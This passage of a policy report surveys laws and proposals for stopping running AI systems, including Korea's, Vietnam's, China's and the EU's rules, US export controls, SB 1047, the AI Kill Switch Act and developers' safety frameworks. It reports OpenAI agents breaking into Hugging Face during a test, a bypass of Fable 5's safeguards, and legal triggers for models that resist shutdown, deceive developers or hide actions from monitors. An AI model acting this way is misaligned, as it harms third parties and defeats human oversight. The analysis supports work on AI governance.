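| Korea, Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization (2020 version) | The head of any central government agency may request an emergency shutdown | Imminent harm to life or body | Yes |
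| Korea, Framework Act on AI (2026) | The science minister may order a company to end a violation | A breach of safety duties, established by an investigation | Only if ending the breach means ending the service |
| Vietnam, Law on AI (2026) | Developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall the system; state agencies may require suspension or recall | A serious incident | Yes |
| China, generative AI measures (2023) | Providers must stop illegal content; regulators may suspend the service | Illegal content; for regulators, a serious violation or a refusal to correct one | The service, not the model |
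| China, human-like AI measures (2026) | Providers must limit or stop the service; regulators may order it to stop | A major security threat; for regulators, a serious violation or a refusal to correct one | The service, not the model |
| California, AI Transparency Act | The provider must revoke a customer's licence within 96 hours | The customer has modified the system so that it can't label its output as AI-generated | Only that customer's use |

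The EU has the most detailed rules, but the stop button that article 14 requires is for the deployer's own staff, and no public authority can press it. The duties for high-risk systems take effect in stages, so they may not yet bind a particular deployer. The pump maker's purchasing agent would probably never count as high-risk, because that category covers uses such as hiring, credit and critical infrastructure.

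National authorities in the EU can order companies to correct, withdraw or recall a dangerous AI system, and may give them up to 15 working days to do so. A recall can include disabling the system. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and lost their access within about two days.

A company that sells another firm's high-risk system under its own name can become the system's legal provider. The duty to correct or disable the system then passes from the original developer to that company, which may be less able to do it. The developer must give the new provider information and technical access.

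Korea's power to order an emergency shutdown is the most direct in the table. The company must comply unless it has good cause not to. However, the law only lets the minister recommend that companies build an emergency shutdown, so a company that never built one might argue that it has good cause. The trigger is also narrow because it requires a threat to someone's life or body, which neither the Hugging Face break-in nor the bearings orders posed.

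Vietnam divides responsibility more clearly than any other country in the survey. When an incident occurs, developers and providers must act at once, deployers and users must report it and help, and the state can step in. For systems already running when the law took effect in March 2026, the state may also order suspension if there is a risk of serious harm, even without an incident. That power lasts for a transition period of 12 months, or 18 months in health care, education and finance.

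China wrote its measures mainly to control information. Regulators usually suspend a service only after a warning and a deadline for corrections. But the 2026 measures usefully require providers to keep the relevant records when they stop a service because of a security threat, which no other law in the survey does.

None of these laws covers the servers, processors or power supply that a deployment runs on. None requires companies that run different parts of the same agent to stop them together. Most also rely on the company to decide when its own system has become dangerous enough to stop.

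The United Kingdom had no binding AI statute as of July 2026. In the United States, a June 2026 executive order set up a voluntary scheme that gives the government up to 30 days of access to some frontier models before developers release them to other partners. The order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing. The voluntary accord that six AI companies signed at the White House in September recommends internal controls and audits but contains nothing about halting a system.

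State laws mostly require reports. Under California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, a developer must report if its model deceives it to get around controls and this materially increases catastrophic risk. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an authority within 24 hours. Neither law gives the officials who receive the report power to interrupt the model.

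### Powers borrowed from other laws

With no AI law to use, the US government stopped Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June through export controls. It has not published the legal basis, but the law professor Alan Rozenshtein set out the likeliest one in Lawfare, a publication on national-security law. It works in three steps:

1. The Export Administration Regulations cover intangible technology as well as physical goods, so they could apply to an AI model.
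2. Under the "deemed export" rule, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. The government can therefore restrict access by a French engineer in Ohio.
3. The Commerce Department can send a company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement immediately, without the public consultation that a new regulation would need.

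Anthropic couldn't tell which of its users were foreign, so a restriction on some of them became a shutdown for all.

Rozenshtein finds this framework plausible on its face. One might object that a person who sends questions to Fable 5 never receives the model, because its parameters stay on the servers. A court would have to decide whether the answers alone count as a release of controlled technology.

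Even if the order was lawful, export control is a poor general-purpose way to stop AI systems. It applies to foreigners' access, so it can't directly stop an American user from misusing a model, or stop a model that is causing harm by itself. It also becomes weaker as providers get better at checking nationality. A provider that knew every user's citizenship could have complied in June while leaving the model on for every American. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises Rozenshtein's main complaint that the government has enormous power over frontier AI but no coherent standard for when to use it.

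The government can also request a stop without ordering one. In June, OpenAI delayed the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, under protest, although its agreements with the government were only voluntary. Such a request is fast, but there is no order for a court to review.

Regulators can use consumer law to make a company delete an AI model. Everalbum, a photo-storage company, trained a face-recognition model on its users' pictures without proper consent. In 2021, the Federal Trade Commission ordered it to delete the face data and any model it had developed with them. Deleting only the pictures would have let the company keep the model. Models are quick to copy, and outsiders can't readily confirm that a company has deleted every copy. The Commission relied on a sworn statement from Everalbum.

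### California's "full shutdown"

California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have required developers of the largest models to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" promptly. This meant ending the model's training and shutting down the model and all modified versions that the developer controlled, so a copy that someone else had downloaded and retrained would have kept running.

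Developers would also have had to describe in advance when they would use the shutdown and consider whether it could disrupt critical infrastructure. Companies that operate large computing clusters would have needed a shutdown capability too in some circumstances. The bill gave no official the power to order a deployed model to stop. Newsom's executive order of September 2026 hasn't created that power either, but it has so far led to recommendations and draft legislation.

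A narrower California bill, the PAUSE Act, would have applied to companion chatbots but did not become law. If a user credibly expressed a crisis twice within 72 hours, the chatbot would have had to stop conversing until a human moderator working for the company had reviewed the case.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. According to Perez, it is the first American proposal to give a public authority power over an AI system in operation. The details below come from the sponsors' draft of 13 July.

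The bill would apply to a company that meets three conditions:

- It operates an AI system whose development used computing worth more than $100 million at cloud prices.
- It makes the system available to others, for example through a programming interface.
- It and its affiliates earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous year.

This would leave out the pump maker and a developer that kept its only powerful model to itself. The Secretary of Homeland Security would update the definitions every year, taking into account how developers distribute their models' parameters. The draft doesn't explain how a developer could stop copies of an open-weight model.

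In addition to the shutdown capabilities described earlier, covered companies would need a way to suspend a particular account or pattern of use. They would have 15 days to report an incident. The Secretary, acting through the head of the federal cybersecurity agency CISA, could order a proportionate response after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. First, however, the Secretary would have to determine that one of four things had happened:

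- The system interfered with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- Its unintended conduct killed at least ten people or caused at least $100 million in damage.
- It concealed a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- It went out of control, which includes pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

Only the second of these requires actual harm. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026) presents the bill as a response to AI systems that can cause catastrophic harm. But the definition of losing control, read literally, would cover an agent that pursued a harmless goal nobody had given it. The main protection against overreaction is the requirement that the response be proportionate.

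The draft also excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, so OpenAI could have argued that the attack was not a covered incident. The government could have replied that the exclusion ends when agents leave a controlled environment, because the bill's definition of red-teaming requires one. This ambiguity is serious because in August Lieu cited AI models' unauthorised hacking of other companies as a reason to pass the bill quickly (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026).

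The draft bill probably wouldn't have authorised the June withdrawal. The government's evidence was a way around Fable 5's safeguards, which would count under the bill only if it led to one of the four listed events. The government could still have used export controls, because the bill doesn't restrict its other powers.

After an order, the company would have to preserve the model's parameters and operating records, tell users how the order might affect them, and confirm that it had complied. Officials would then check its compliance through an audit, operating data or an inspection. The U.S. House of Representatives draft sets a penalty of up to $20 million for each day a company defies an order. Defying an order for 25 days could cost the smallest covered company as much as a year's revenue from the technology, but would cost a company with $50 billion in such revenue at most 1% of it.

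A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider a stop order, and the Secretary would have five days to answer. If the Secretary didn't answer, the request would fail. The request would not suspend the order, so a mistaken stop could last a week before the deadline for an answer. A federal appeals court could also review the order. The draft sets no expiry date for an order and no conditions for restarting the system.

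In early October, the bill was before a House subcommittee, with Moran as its only cosponsor. In November, Feldgoise and colleagues still listed it as a proposal, alongside a Senate bill, S. 5417, and a kill-switch bill from Representative Kean. Bills that haven't passed when the present Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

### What developers have committed to

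The companies' own safety frameworks mainly govern whether to develop or release a model. According to Perez, they provide very little for one that is already running:

- Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (version 3.4, July 2026) describes three situations that depend on what competitors are doing. In two of them, Anthropic commits to delaying development and deployment as needed.
- Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (April 2026) provides for withholding a model if the remaining risk is unacceptable. DeepMind makes that judgement before deployment.
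- OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) commits the company to halt further development of a model that reaches its "Critical" level of capability until it has specified adequate safeguards.
- Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard (2022) comes closest. Developers have to describe how they would return to an earlier version or turn off features, and how long this would take to reach every user. Discontinuing a system is one option if evidence shows that it isn't fit for its purpose.

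Companies that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models promise to restrict, withdraw or recall a model if they can't establish that its systemic risks are acceptable, an assessment each company makes itself.

Developers sometimes stop more than their frameworks require. OpenAI shut down the research model behind the Hugging Face attack, and in August 2026 it paused internal work on its Astra model that did not meet stronger security controls. Anthropic disclosed the same month that it had undone part of a model's training in February and frozen some of its training environments in April, neither of which it had announced at the time. Outsiders may therefore learn of a voluntary stop only months later.

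A useful framework would specify what evidence triggers a stop on a running model, which employee may order one at night, and what conditions must be met before restarting. A company could adopt such a framework without a new law, but it could also weaken a voluntary rule just when following it became expensive.

### Whether officials should have the power

In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Klaassen and Frazier (2026) warn that it is still "dangerously unclear" who would use an AI kill switch, what it would shut off and when that would be justified. They cite a poll in which six in ten US adults saw at least a moderate risk that AI will someday destroy humanity, and half wanted a pause in development. This public concern gives legislators a reason to pass a law before they have settled these questions.

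The main argument for letting governments order a stop is that a developer loses money whenever it stops its own model. An official doesn't lose money this way and can compel several companies to act at once, which a volunteer group can't do. After the Conficker computer worm began spreading in November 2008, antivirus companies, internet registries and service providers formed a group to contain it. One participant later said the group "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do", because anyone it tried to force would have left.

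Officials also answer to legislatures and courts. The AI Kill Switch Act would require a report to Congress on every order. But under the Act, freedom-of-information laws would not cover the non-public information that companies submit, so the public might never see the evidence for a stop.

The German broadcaster DW points out that the Act would still depend on the cooperation of profit-driven companies. The Secretary would order the company to act and would have no direct way to shut the system down. Daily fines and inspections would make refusal expensive for a company in the United States, but would not help against an operator who is abroad or cannot be identified.

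Political misuse of a stop power is a realistic danger. Earlier in 2026, the US government tried to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a move that Rozenshtein calls legally dubious. In June, the same government ordered the company to bar foreigners from its two newest models and never published its evidence. Other developers could reasonably fear that a broad stop power would be used to punish them, although this history doesn't prove that the June order was political. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, provided it does so through a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

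Other critics think the switch itself would be dangerous. A 2026 Washington Examiner article is headlined *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it*. CyberScoop's opinion article *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip’s mistakes* warns that mandatory switches would threaten the security of critical infrastructure and weaken American leadership in AI. The Clipper Chip was an encryption chip that the US government promoted in the 1990s, with a built-in way for the authorities to read messages. Critics feared that others would exploit this backdoor.

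The comparison with Clipper fits licensed chips better than this bill. Clipper would have added a new way into each device, whereas the bill mostly requires developers to keep a capability that many already have. Anthropic withdrew two models within hours in June without any such law. The economic objection is stronger, because losing a model harms hospitals and banks even if the order is lawful and the switch is secure.

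Time limits would reduce both the economic harm and the scope for misuse. Perez recommends that an emergency order state its reasons, limit disruption to other users, set conditions for restarting, and expire after a short period unless officials show again that it is necessary. A short order also needs less evidence. By the earlier formula, a stop is worthwhile if the probability of danger exceeds C / (C + L), where C is the cost of a needless stop and L the loss that a justified one averts. Suppose withdrawing a model costs its users $10 million a day and could avert a loss of $1 billion:

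- A 30-day order costs $300 million, so the probability of danger has to exceed 23%.
- A three-day order costs $30 million, so it has to exceed only about 3%.

This assumes that three days are enough to prevent the loss or to find better evidence. If they aren't, officials can renew the order, but they have to justify it again with whatever they have learned.

Getting better evidence requires access to the model and its records. Regulators are only beginning to build the capacity to test models themselves, so an official deciding whether to stop one may have to rely on what its developer says. Perez therefore proposes giving supervising authorities and independent evaluators an enforceable right to the evidence.

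The people who see the harm first should be able to start the process of stopping a system. Under the EU's rules, a hospital that notices dangerous advice has to suspend its own use and report the problem, but it has no say in whether the model keeps running elsewhere. Someone harmed by an AI decision can complain to an authority, which only has to take the complaint into account.

Under the US TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025, a person shown in an intimate image published without consent can ask a platform to remove it, and the platform must do so within 48 hours, without a court order. A similar rule for AI could require a provider to review a credible report of danger within a fixed time, and to pause the agent involved if the provider can't rule out the danger. Shutting down the whole model at one person's request would be too disruptive.
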